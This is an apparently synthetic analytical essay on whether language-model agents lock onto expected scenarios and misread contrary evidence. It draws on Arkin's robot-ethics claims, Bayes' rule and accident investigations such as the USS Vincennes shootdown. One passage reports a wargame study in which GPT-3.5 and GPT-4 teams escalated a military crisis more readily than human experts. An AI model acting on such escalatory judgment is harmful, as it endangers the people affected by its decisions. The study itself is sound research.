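# Do language model agents lock onto expected scenarios and misread contrary evidence?

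## The claim that machines would not make this error

Scenario fulfillment means unconsciously making new evidence fit a scenario one already has in mind. US Navy investigators used the term to explain why the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It is a type of expectancy error, in which someone misreads a situation as the one they expected, although the available data point to another. Expectancy errors occur in aviation accidents as well as in combat.

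Some writers on military robots have argued that machines could be free of this error. Their argument predates ChatGPT and other products built on large language models. People now use these models as agents, which call tools, read the results and decide what to do next, often with nobody checking each step. An agent that settles on a wrong account of its situation can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, so it matters whether the argument holds for agents too.

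### Arkin's argument

The best-known version of this claim comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studied armed robots with US Army funding. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gave six reasons to think that autonomous robots might one day treat civilians better than soldiers do. The fourth is that robots can avoid scenario fulfillment, which he describes as "a form of premature cognitive closure" in which people under stress distort or neglect contradictory information and use new information only in ways that fit their existing beliefs. He adds that "[r]obots need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior", but the passage offers no mechanism or experiment to support this.

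Arkin relies on Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, for the *Vincennes* case. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) gives the full reference, which is Sagan's chapter "Rules of Engagement" in *Avoiding War*, a 1991 book on crisis management. Arkin cites Sagan only for the human failure. His sentence about robots has no citation, and he draws the inference from the human failure to robots himself.

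Some sources state the claim more strongly than others. It goes back at least to a 2007 technical report by Arkin, and lemonodor's blog post *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008) reproduces that report's list of reasons. In November 2008 the New York Times wrote that designers could make robots "invulnerable" to the problem, in a passage quoted in Episcopal Café's *Giving combat drones ethical judgment*. Arkin's later wording is milder. In a chapter for a 2017 volume from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), he writes that robots "can be developed so that they are not vulnerable". In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy summarises Arkin's 2009 book as saying that robotic weapons would not be subject to the same cognitive biases as soldiers. Schieman's version is much easier to refute, because it sounds like a claim about a property that machines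 have anyway, while Arkin's 2017 wording is about what engineers could achieve with effort.

Arkin's list also includes two separate claims, that engineers can build a robot without the fear, anger and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgment, and that a robot need not distort new information to fit what it already believes. Arkin numbers them separately, though he includes stress in his account of scenario fulfillment, which suggests that he saw it as the usual trigger. But a calm person can also explain away a reading that doesn't fit. Kristen Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, reexamined the *Vincennes* case in her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), and concluded that stress had mattered less there than first diagnosed. If she was right, a crew without fear might have made the same mistake, and the case for machines has to rest on how they handle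 evidence.

Arkin had in mind a machine that people program with explicit rules. In the UNODA chapter, he writes that autonomy, to a roboticist, means handing decisions to a machine "pre-programmed by a human". His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists embedding an ethical code in a robot's controller as one of the project's two aims. A module called the "ethical governor" did this by checking each proposed lethal action against a set of rules. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, explains that each rule has a logical form, which the designers write in propositional logic or in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may attack only if doing so would break none of these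 prohibitions and a human commander has imposed an obligation to attack. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the robot's planning system so that the robot can look for another course of action, and it warns the operator where necessary.

The governor checks actions, but scenario fulfillment is a fault in perception and inference. The governor's rules stay the same whatever the robot expects, so it is understandable that a designer would expect the robot to resist wishful reading. But a rule against firing on civilian aircraft protects an airliner only if another part of the system has classified it as an airliner. Arkin himself lists better target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remained, so even for purpose-built robots, the claim about evidence was a hope about components that nobody had yet built.

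Arkin hedged this claim. In 2013 he called his laboratory's work "baby-steps", and his group had tested its prototype only in simulation. In a debate in *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) argued that such weapons should be used only for narrow missions, such as countersniper operations, and only in wars between states, where robots would meet fewer civilians. He wanted the weapons to work alongside soldiers rather than replace them, and he supported a moratorium until research had shown whether the humanitarian benefits were real. Two years later he thought that use in battle was probably a decade or two away.

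### Carrying the claim over to language models

Others have since expressed a similar hope about AI in general, including language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that, to some, AI promises better military decisions "while reducing the influence of human error and emotions". The paper describes this view in order to test it. The phrase combines Arkin's two claims but omits his condition that somebody must design the machine to be free of the fault. It is also vaguer than anything Arkin wrote, because "human error" covers arithmetic mistakes as well as scenario fulfillment. A person could share the hope without thinking that language models are immune to scenario fulfillment.

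In their wargame, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advised the US president during an invented crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, simulated teams of players in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. In the first of the game's two moves, the simulated teams were more willing to escalate than the human teams. Both models are long out of date, so these results don't describe current models, but they do show that a machine won't necessarily be restrained even if it lacks fear. Lamparth and colleagues also mention that when the US military tried replacing human players in earlier wargames with computer models, play became more "rational" and the use of nuclear weapons increased.

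The wargame does little to test the claim about evidence. In the second move, the players learned that a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Some teams read that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to keep the status quo, and both the people and the models chose differently depending on which they had read. But these were different teams with different briefings. A test of scenario fulfillment requires giving a team contrary evidence after it has committed to a view of China's intentions, and the game never did this.

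Arkin's argument may not apply to language models. A language model learns how to weigh evidence by predicting vast amounts of mostly human writing, not from a list of rules, and its developers then train it further towards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Human writing contains many examples of people explaining away what they did not expect. Lamparth and colleagues also cite early tests in which language models were open to influence in much the way that people are. However, developers can train models directly to reach correct conclusions, including when the obvious first guess is wrong, and they can do so at a scale that no school for officers or pilots could match. Neither consideration settles much without experiments.

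### How a language model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. By itself it cannot look anything up or change anything in the world. To make an agent of it, developers run it in a loop inside a piece of software called a scaffold. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its web shop has stopped taking payments. The work then goes roughly like this:

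1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which contains the task, some standing instructions and a description of the tools available, such as one for reading log files.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a continuation. It may begin with some reasoning, for instance that the database is probably overloaded, and end with a tool call, a short request in a fixed format for the database log.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the tool and collects the result.
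4. The scaffold adds the result to the end of everything written so far. This growing text is the model's context.
5. The model reads the whole context and writes its next step, which may be another tool call or a final answer.

The model normally does not change during such a run. It carries its context from one step to the next, including its own earlier words. By the fifth step, the context contains both the remark about an overloaded database and a log that shows a normal load, and both affect what the model writes next. An early guess can therefore influence the model as if it were evidence. A human investigator runs a similar risk with notes and memory. The agent has one advantage in that the conflicting log also stays in its context word for word, while a person might have forgotten it.

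A reasoning model is trained to write intermediate steps before it answers, and some scaffolds discard the steps it wrote on earlier turns. Many scaffolds also replace the older parts of a long context with a summary, which can keep a conclusion but omit the evidence against it.

### Four biases that are easy to confuse

Psychologists have names for several ways of mishandling evidence, and people who write about language models have borrowed most of them, sometimes carelessly. For an agent, "belief" can mean something observable: the probability it states, the answer it gives, or the hypothesis its actions fit. The table uses the web shop again.

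| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An initial, often irrelevant, value pulls a later estimate towards it. | The fault report happens to be number 9,000, and the agent's estimate of lost orders comes out higher than it would have for report number 12. |
| Premature commitment | The agent settles on one interpretation so early that it shuts out useful revision. | After a single error message the agent decides that the database is at fault and sets about repairing it. |
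| Belief persistence | The agent keeps a belief more firmly than the evidence received since then warrants. | The log shows a normal load, and the agent remains almost as sure as before that the database is overloaded. |
| Confirmation bias | The agent seeks or reads evidence in ways that favour its current hypothesis. | The agent opens only database logs, or takes the normal load for a lull between two peaks. |

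Anchoring requires only a number, not a hypothesis. Premature commitment means settling on an answer too early, though the answer may turn out to be right. Confirmation bias and belief persistence are harder to distinguish. Confirmation bias affects which evidence an agent looks for and how it interprets that evidence, while belief persistence affects how much the agent changes its view once it has the evidence. The two can occur separately, since an agent could read only database logs but weigh every line properly, or run exactly the right test and then disregard the result. Scenario fulfillment falls under confirmation bias, in the interpretation of evidence rather than the search for it. Expectancy error refers to the outcome, whatever its cause.

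### Bayes' rule as the yardstick

To call a belief too firm, one needs a standard for how firm it should be. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies one. It starts from the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E arrives, and gives the posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(E | H) stands for the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

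In an invented example, a warship's radar picks up an aircraft that is either an attacker or an airliner, and the officer in charge puts the probability of an attacker at 0.6. The radar then shows the aircraft climbing, which 5% of attackers and 90% of airliners do at this stage of an approach. Out of 1,000 such contacts, 600 would be attackers, 30 of them climbing, and 400 would be airliners, 360 of them climbing. Only 30 of the 390 climbing aircraft would be attackers, so the probability of an attack has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.08, and an officer who still feels 60% sure is making an error.

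Suppose the officer instead starts with a 0.99 probability of an attack, perhaps because of a reliable warning. Out of 10,000 contacts, 9,900 would be attackers, and 495 of those would climb. Of the 100 airliners, 90 would climb. The probability that a climbing contact is an attacker is then 495 out of 585, or about 0.85. The officer has weighed the same strong evidence correctly and still thinks an attack is likely, so holding on to a belief against contrary evidence is not always an error. Experienced people often do well by trusting a strong expectation, because they have recognised a familiar kind of situation from its first few signs.

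Under the rule, the officer's confidence in an attack must still fall. In this example, climbing is 18 times as likely for an airliner as for an attacker, so each piece of evidence of that strength divides the odds of an attack by 18. A second piece would lower the officer's probability of an attack from 0.85 to about 0.23, but only if it were independent of the first, such as an airliner's identification signal. Another radar sweep showing the same climb would add very little.

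The arithmetic also shows where expectation can cause errors. The prior may be too high, if the warning was only a rumour. The officer may revise the likelihoods after the fact, deciding that attackers often climb, so that the climb no longer counts against an attack. Or someone may misread the evidence before the officer updates on it. According to Rochlin, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistakenly reported a possible fighter descending towards the ship. In the invented case, an officer who starts at 0.6 and hears that the aircraft is not climbing will move to about 0.93 by correctly applying Bayes' rule to a false report. An agent can make the same kind of error by misdescribing what a tool has returned and then reasoning soundly from that description.

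The decision to fire depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on the probability that the target is hostile. Another of Arkin's six reasons applies here: a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for more evidence. A machine could therefore hold unwarranted beliefs and still do less harm than a frightened crew, so a low rate of harmful actions would not show that an agent interprets evidence well.

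### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

The cleanest test is to give two agents the same evidence and vary only something that should not affect their conclusions, such as the order of the evidence, an irrelevant number in the prompt, or whether the agent first had to write down a guess. The claim that machines would not make this error gains support if both agents reach about the same probability, and if that probability is close to the one given by Bayes' rule in cases where the experimenter knows the right inputs. The support would be stronger if agents also chose tests that could prove them wrong, reported unwelcome results accurately, and kept doing so late in a long run, with many pages of their own reasoning in the context.

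Evidence against the claim would include a first guess that keeps shaping the answer after decisive contrary evidence, tool results that the agent redescribes to fit its hypothesis, or an answer that stays the same when the experimenter removes or reverses the evidence for it. A wrong answer alone proves little, because the agent may not have known enough. Frequent revision does not support the claim either, because an agent that drops a well-founded belief at the first objection also departs from Bayes' rule, by updating too much rather than too little.

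Evidence that existing agents make this error would refute the idea that machines avoid it simply because they are machines. It would not refute Arkin's more careful statement that robots need not be vulnerable, since someone might yet build one that is not. Arkin's standard was also that robots do better than human soldiers, and he did not expect perfection. To test the claim by that standard, experimenters have to give people and agents the same task. An agent that made the error half as often as people do would meet the standard without being immune to the error.

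## What accident investigations found in combat and aviation

Arkin took his example of human failure from the USS *Vincennes*. His diagnosis is easier to check there than in most accidents because the cruiser's Aegis combat system recorded its radar measurements and many of its operators' button presses. Investigators could compare the data available on the crew's screens with what the crew remembered seeing. The altitudes differed by thousands of feet, and people who have studied the case still disagree about why.

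### What the Vincennes crew expected

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

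The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. In April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from the airfield at Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships in the same waters. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14, a more capable fighter, to the same airfield, and the regional command warned the *Vincennes* about it. Intelligence reports predicted trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Ships had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Airliners and military aircraft shared the Bandar Abbas airfield, and when Flight 655 took off from it, the *Vincennes* was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats.

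Other information should have tempered the expectation. The airline schedule listed civilian departures from Bandar Abbas at six times that Sunday, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. On an ordinary day, a plane leaving the airfield was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gun battle made a fighter more likely, since fighters had joined the last one, but nobody on board had a good basis for estimating how much more likely.

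### Seven minutes

An aircraft's transponder answers radio interrogations with a code in one of several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. The table compares the Aegis recording with the crew's reports and memories, with times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
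|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A contact 47 miles away at 900 feet, answering in Mode III | Several men thought they heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14. The room denied it. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor announced a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s had used. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that an F-14 was approaching. |
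| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire. Some operators later remembered the plane starting to descend. |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | Towards the end of this minute, reports of falling altitude reached the captain's team. |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key. The identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet and 445 knots. |

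The airliner climbed all the way from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it.

The false Mode II reading probably came from a different aircraft. To interrogate a plane, the identification supervisor selected its symbol on his screen, and his equipment accepted replies from that location. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds after take-off. The symbol moved with the plane, but the zone from which the equipment accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had replied, because radio signals were travelling unusually far that day.

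The crew had several chances to catch the mistake. Someone looked for the flight in the airline schedule but didn't find it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, blames the dim lighting, a time-zone difference and the plane's departure 27 minutes late. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the captain's team, interrogated the plane again after the Mode II report and received only Mode III. An F-14 could have answered that way too, but the result should have made the crew less sure that the plane was one. Another officer saw the plane climbing and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark.

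The *Vincennes* crew also took the plane's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility. The command had briefed arriving ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency, so silence there did not help distinguish an F-14 from an airliner. The crew also called on the international distress frequency, where an answer was more likely, but Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening.

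Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on an air-warfare officer for the rest. The large displays in front of them could not show altitude as it changed. The officer had a smaller readout that could, and Crist criticised him for passing on reports of a descent without checking it. Rogers therefore relied on trusted colleagues for the reports of a descent. It is unclear whether those reports determined his decision to fire. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. He also argued that the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the contact would still have been an unidentified aircraft, presumed hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

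### How the USS Sides read the same contact

The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, tracked the same plane and heard the cruiser's crew call it an F-14. An operator on the *Sides* read the plane's civilian code and took it to be a regular Iranian airline flight. A shipmate recalled passing this on to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

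According to Cox, the captain of the *Sides*, Commander David Carlson, had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at the plane to see whether it would react, as a fighter with a warning receiver probably would. The plane didn't react, gave off none of the emissions expected from an F-14, and kept climbing. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes*, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

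The evidence from 1988 is less clear. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, an officer of the *Sides*, whose name is redacted, said the contact was not a threat. His reasons included the lack of emissions and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The second reason suggests he had not ruled out that the plane was an F-14, so he may have been surer that it was harmless than that it was an airliner.

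The comparison still shows that the data could be read correctly in the time available, even after someone had announced an F-14. It does not isolate the effect of expectation, because the two crews' situations differed in other ways. The *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the plane was not flying straight at it, so its crew risked less by being wrong than the crew of the *Vincennes* believed they did.

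### The evidence for scenario fulfillment

Fogarty could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the tapes, so he asked the navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to judge whether the situation had affected the crew's perception. They arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their analysis, he wrote that the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor had become convinced that the plane was an F-14. After that, the coordinator appeared to have distorted data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Fogarty labeled this "Scenario fulfillment" and added that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

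Crist argued the point more firmly, writing that the coordinator's own screen must have shown a steady climb, so he could not have been reporting what it displayed. The coordinator said he broke in on the shared voice circuit whenever he could because he feared that the gunboats were distracting everyone from the plane. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. He plainly believed the plane was attacking. But the tapes could show only that his reports were wrong. Investigators inferred the cause, largely because they had found no technical fault that would explain the reports.

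Fogarty also offered a more ordinary explanation. In the excitement, the coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or he might have swapped the two figures on his screen. This fits well with Crist's comment that the coordinator was reporting a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. If someone reads 12, 11 and 10 miles as 12,000, 11,000 and 10,000 feet, a plane that is only coming closer will seem to descend at the same rate. The coordinator remembered the plane at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This kind of mistake doesn't require unconscious distortion, although a crew expecting an attack would have been less likely to question it.

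Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that nobody can check what the coordinator said, because the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. Investigators had only the crew's memories of the reports, and some of these were certainly wrong. The air controllers' supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but Fogarty matched that altitude to a moment 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the plane was falling into the sea. At least two other men gave the same altitude for moments before the launch, as did the ship's message to headquarters later that day. The crew may have picked up the number from one another before investigators began interviewing them on 6 July.

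Roberts, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, also traced how Fogarty's suggestion that stress may have mattered became an accepted finding. After reading Fogarty's report, five psychologists told Congress in October 1988 that human failings under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shooting. Congress then funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, and studies from that programme cited the *Vincennes* as an example of the problem they were meant to investigate.

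Yet a medical team that spent three days with the crew that August doubted the diagnosis, according to a passage Roberts quotes from Rogers's memoir. The team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misperceive their displays in the same way. The objection would be fair if each of them had judged the altitude alone, but they were listening to the same circuit, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the men who supported the coordinator had reached their conclusion independently. One insistent speaker could have given them all the same false memory. Rogers also had an interest in an explanation that cleared his crew.

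### The wrong aircraft

Rogers offered another explanation, which Dotterway tested in her thesis. American and allied ships shared their radar contacts over a data link, and each contact had a four-digit track number. According to Rogers, the number for the airliner changed without anyone alerting him:

1. The *Vincennes* detected the airliner and gave it the number 4474.
2. The *Sides* detected it too and reported it over the link as 4131.
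3. The Aegis computer recognised that the two tracks were the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for other uses. It gave the operators no alert.
4. The destroyer USS *Spruance* then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* passed that track on to the *Vincennes*.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number rather than selecting the airliner's symbol, and the screen showed the data for the A-6.

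Rogers heard that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Cox accepts this account and writes that the report was "true, but for the wrong aircraft".

The tapes support much of Rogers's account. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that the track number changed at 06:48 and that the *Manchester* reported a different aircraft as 4474 at 06:51. At 06:52 an operator on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. So someone on the ship did call up the wrong plane, at about the time Rogers says he asked his question. Fogarty still ruled out a mix-up of tracks, reasoning that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But Rogers's account depends on two aircraft having the number 4474 one after the other, which Fogarty's reasoning does not address.

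The crew's mistaken memories of speed and altitude also fit the A-6 better than the idea that they saw what they expected. The airliner never flew faster than about 385 knots, yet two men recalled speeds of 445 and 450. Another remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet when the airliner was 25 miles away and, according to Aegis, at only 8,400 feet. Men imagining an attack could have come up with these figures, but it would be odd for them to come so close to the readings for the A-6. Confusing range with altitude would not explain the speeds.

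Dotterway plotted 18 altitudes that crew members recalled. Until 06:52, most were within 2,000 feet of the Aegis record. After that, many were well below it, by as much as 7,000 feet, and she concluded that the crew had been describing two planes, one climbing and one descending. The plots are weaker evidence than the tapes because she had to sort the recollections into two groups after seeing how far each was from the truth, and any set of memories that mixes accurate and low figures will divide that way. Some of the low figures may also describe the falling wreckage.

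The mix-up also doesn't explain important parts of the story. The crew had decided the plane was an F-14 by 06:50, two minutes before anyone looked up the A-6. The coordinator, whose reports of a descent alarmed the others most, remembered noticing the new number when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. Track 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it had probably gone by 06:53:45, around the time Fogarty gives for the first false altitude reports. *The Vicennes incident*, an article published more than five years after the shooting, presents the swapped numbers as only one possible explanation and says some questions may never be answered.

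These accounts are compatible. The wrong track can explain an alarming answer at 20 miles, and a confusion of range with altitude can explain the steady descent that the coordinator called out at the end. Expectation best explains why a single doubtful transponder reading outweighed a repeat test, a colleague's doubt and the altitude on several screens. In the *Vincennes* case, this neglect of contrary evidence, rather than the false descent, most clearly supports Arkin's description of human failure.

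The Vincennes case gives less support to the idea that machines would do better. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis, and the altitude data were correct throughout. But the ship's equipment let an operator attach one aircraft's transponder reply to another, and Aegis changed a track number without alerting anyone. An automated decision-maker that received the false Mode II reply or the data for track 4474 would also have had the wrong facts, even if it weighed them fairly.

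### Other cases of mistaken identity in combat

Similar errors happened long before Aegis. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares the *Vincennes* with the Allied invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when American gunners fired on 144 of their own transport planes off Gela. The planes were showing the agreed recognition lights, but they arrived just after a German raid. When paratroopers began to jump, some gunners mistook the parachutes for those of anti-shipping mines and fired at them. The gunfire destroyed 23 planes, and 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing. The article attributes the error to stress and to gunners seeing what they expected to see. However, some units had never received the message that friendly planes were coming, so missing information caused at least part of the error.

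On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. According to the Air Force's accident investigation, the pilots believed that no friendly aircraft would enter the area before they had searched it. The helicopters were using the wrong transponder code for the zone, and controllers in a radar plane, who should have known about the flight, did not warn the fighters. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters to inspect them and misidentified them as Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-made type. When his wingman radioed that he could see two helicopters, the lead pilot mistook this for agreement that they were Hinds.

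The pilots did seek further evidence, but a brief pass at speed was a poor test, and their case shows how a weak check can make an expectation feel confirmed. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, and electronic checks had not identified them as friendly. The pilots had much less evidence against their expectation than the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had correct altitudes on their screens.

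During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets after the Patriot system misidentified them as missiles. The first was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for that category were broad enough to include a jet returning to base. The Tornado's transponder was not working, and the Patriot crew, who believed that a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile.

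The software applied fixed criteria, unaffected by fear or hope, but its designers had made those criteria too broad, and it was wrong as a result. The crews then started from its conclusion. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software, and that the system had been designed for heavy missile attacks. The war brought few ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, so almost everything a battery could detect was friendly, and even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous. One difficulty in having people supervise automated systems is that the machine itself can give them a mistaken expectation.

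On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second but missed. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken jets returning to their own aircraft carrier for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain and combat team had a poor grasp of the wider situation, that the team failed to back up the captain, and that the cruiser had done limited training with the rest of its group. It also reported problems with identification equipment. The ship had been facing real missiles, so expectation surely mattered, but with so many failures at once, we cannot tell from this case how much.

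### Air Canada 759 and the airline accident studies

Airline crews make similar errors outside combat. Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada Flight 759 was cleared to land on the right-hand of two parallel runways at San Francisco. The left-hand runway was closed and its lights were off. The pilots had overlooked the closure in their briefing material and expected to see two lit runways. They mistook the right-hand runway for the left-hand one and lined up with the taxiway to its right, where four airliners were waiting to depart.

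The pilots noticed lights ahead that puzzled them and asked the tower whether the runway was clear. The controller assured them that it was, but was referring to the correct runway, not the surface they were approaching. The answer about track 4474 had similarly concerned a different plane. The crew abandoned the landing at the last moment, and the aircraft descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away.

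The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2018 that the probable cause was the crew mistaking the taxiway for the runway because they did not know about the closure. It listed expectation bias as a contributing factor, along with fatigue and the crew's failure to set up an instrument that would have shown they were off course. The board noted that many cues distinguished the taxiway from the runway, such as the colour of its lights, but that other cues matched what the pilots expected to see. Those matching cues were enough to sustain the mistake once the pilots had lined up. This is close to a pure expectancy error, because the crew were not under fire and had no reason to want the taxiway to be a runway.

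Studies of many accidents have mostly counted a broader fault called plan continuation error, in which a crew carries on with a plan after conditions have changed enough that it should switch to another, for instance by landing in a thunderstorm. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew had played a part, and identified 302 errors. Crew members failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake in 31 of the accidents, and made poor decisions about how to conduct the flight, which the NTSB called tactical decision errors, in 25. The psychologist Judith Orasanu and her colleagues at NASA later examined these decision errors and found that most were plan continuation errors.

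Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos reached a compatible conclusion in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), which examines 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000. Pressing on with an approach was a recurring theme. At Burbank in 2000, for example, a Southwest Airlines crew continued a landing although the plane was much too high and fast, and it ran off the end of the runway into a street. They argue that experienced crews are prone to this because continuing has nearly always worked before, and because the signs that it won't work this time tend to appear gradually, while the pilots are busy.

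Such counts are only indirect evidence of misread data. A pilot may continue towards a storm because he thinks it is farther away than the radar shows, which would be an expectancy error. Another may read the radar correctly and continue because he is on a schedule or has landed in worse weather before. Investigators classify both as plan continuation errors, and often cannot tell from the accident file which one occurred.

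### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators who know how the flight ended can easily pick out the climbing altitude on the *Vincennes* or the green lights on the taxiway, but they have difficulty judging how those cues looked to crews with many other demands on their attention. Dismukes and his co-authors tried to correct for this by asking whether other experienced pilots, knowing only what the crew knew at the time, might have done the same. They usually concluded that other pilots might have. This method reduces hindsight bias but still relies on the judgment of people who know about the crash.

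Missing records also leave room for interpretation. Besides the lost voice circuits, the *Vincennes* investigation had no taped record of what Rogers and his two senior officers had called up on their own consoles. Air Canada 759's cockpit voice recording was overwritten before investigators could retrieve it, so they relied on interviews for much of what the pilots had said and thought. People's memories of a few confusing seconds are poor evidence of what they perceived, especially once they know what they did.

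Accident files also record only failures. They leave out crews that expected a runway and found one, and crews that expected a runway, saw a taxiway and corrected themselves in time. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (1999), Rhoda and Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined encounters with storms near Dallas–Fort Worth airport and found that pilots flew through in most of them. A crew that crashes after flying into a storm may therefore have made the same decision as many crews that landed safely.

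The *Vincennes* report contains a rare hint of how often an expectation was right. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. A crew with that experience would reasonably have expected a suspicious contact to be military. But the figures are a poor guide to the odds that an unknown plane leaving Bandar Abbas was military, because the ships chose which aircraft to challenge and well over a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the area.

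Without the missing counts, we can't estimate from accidents how often people misread evidence because of what they expect, what error rate a machine would have to beat, or whether people would do better overall by trusting their expectations less. A pilot who doubted every familiar sight would make fewer errors like Air Canada 759's but probably more of other kinds.

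## How experts use expectations, and experiments with officers and pilots

Psychologists have interviewed experts about ordinary decisions and run experiments in which officers and pilots encountered evidence against their expectations. These studies provide some of the information missing from accident files.

### Recognition-primed decisions

In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders for the US Army. He helped found naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty. Klein reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that commanders compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of the cases he examined. In over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical and went straight to the action that usually suits it. The commanders described past fires in interviews, so their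 decisions may sound more direct than they were. The percentages also don't measure how often the commanders were right.

Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes it as two loops, one for recognising the situation and one for checking the action. For a commander who arrives at a burning house, they work roughly like this:

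1. The commander sees smoke at the back of the house and recognises a kitchen fire. The match is usually to a prototype, built up from many fires, rather than to one remembered fire.
2. Recognition brings several things with it: which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people normally do.
3. The commander compares events with those expectancies. If they don't match, he looks for more information and diagnoses the situation again.
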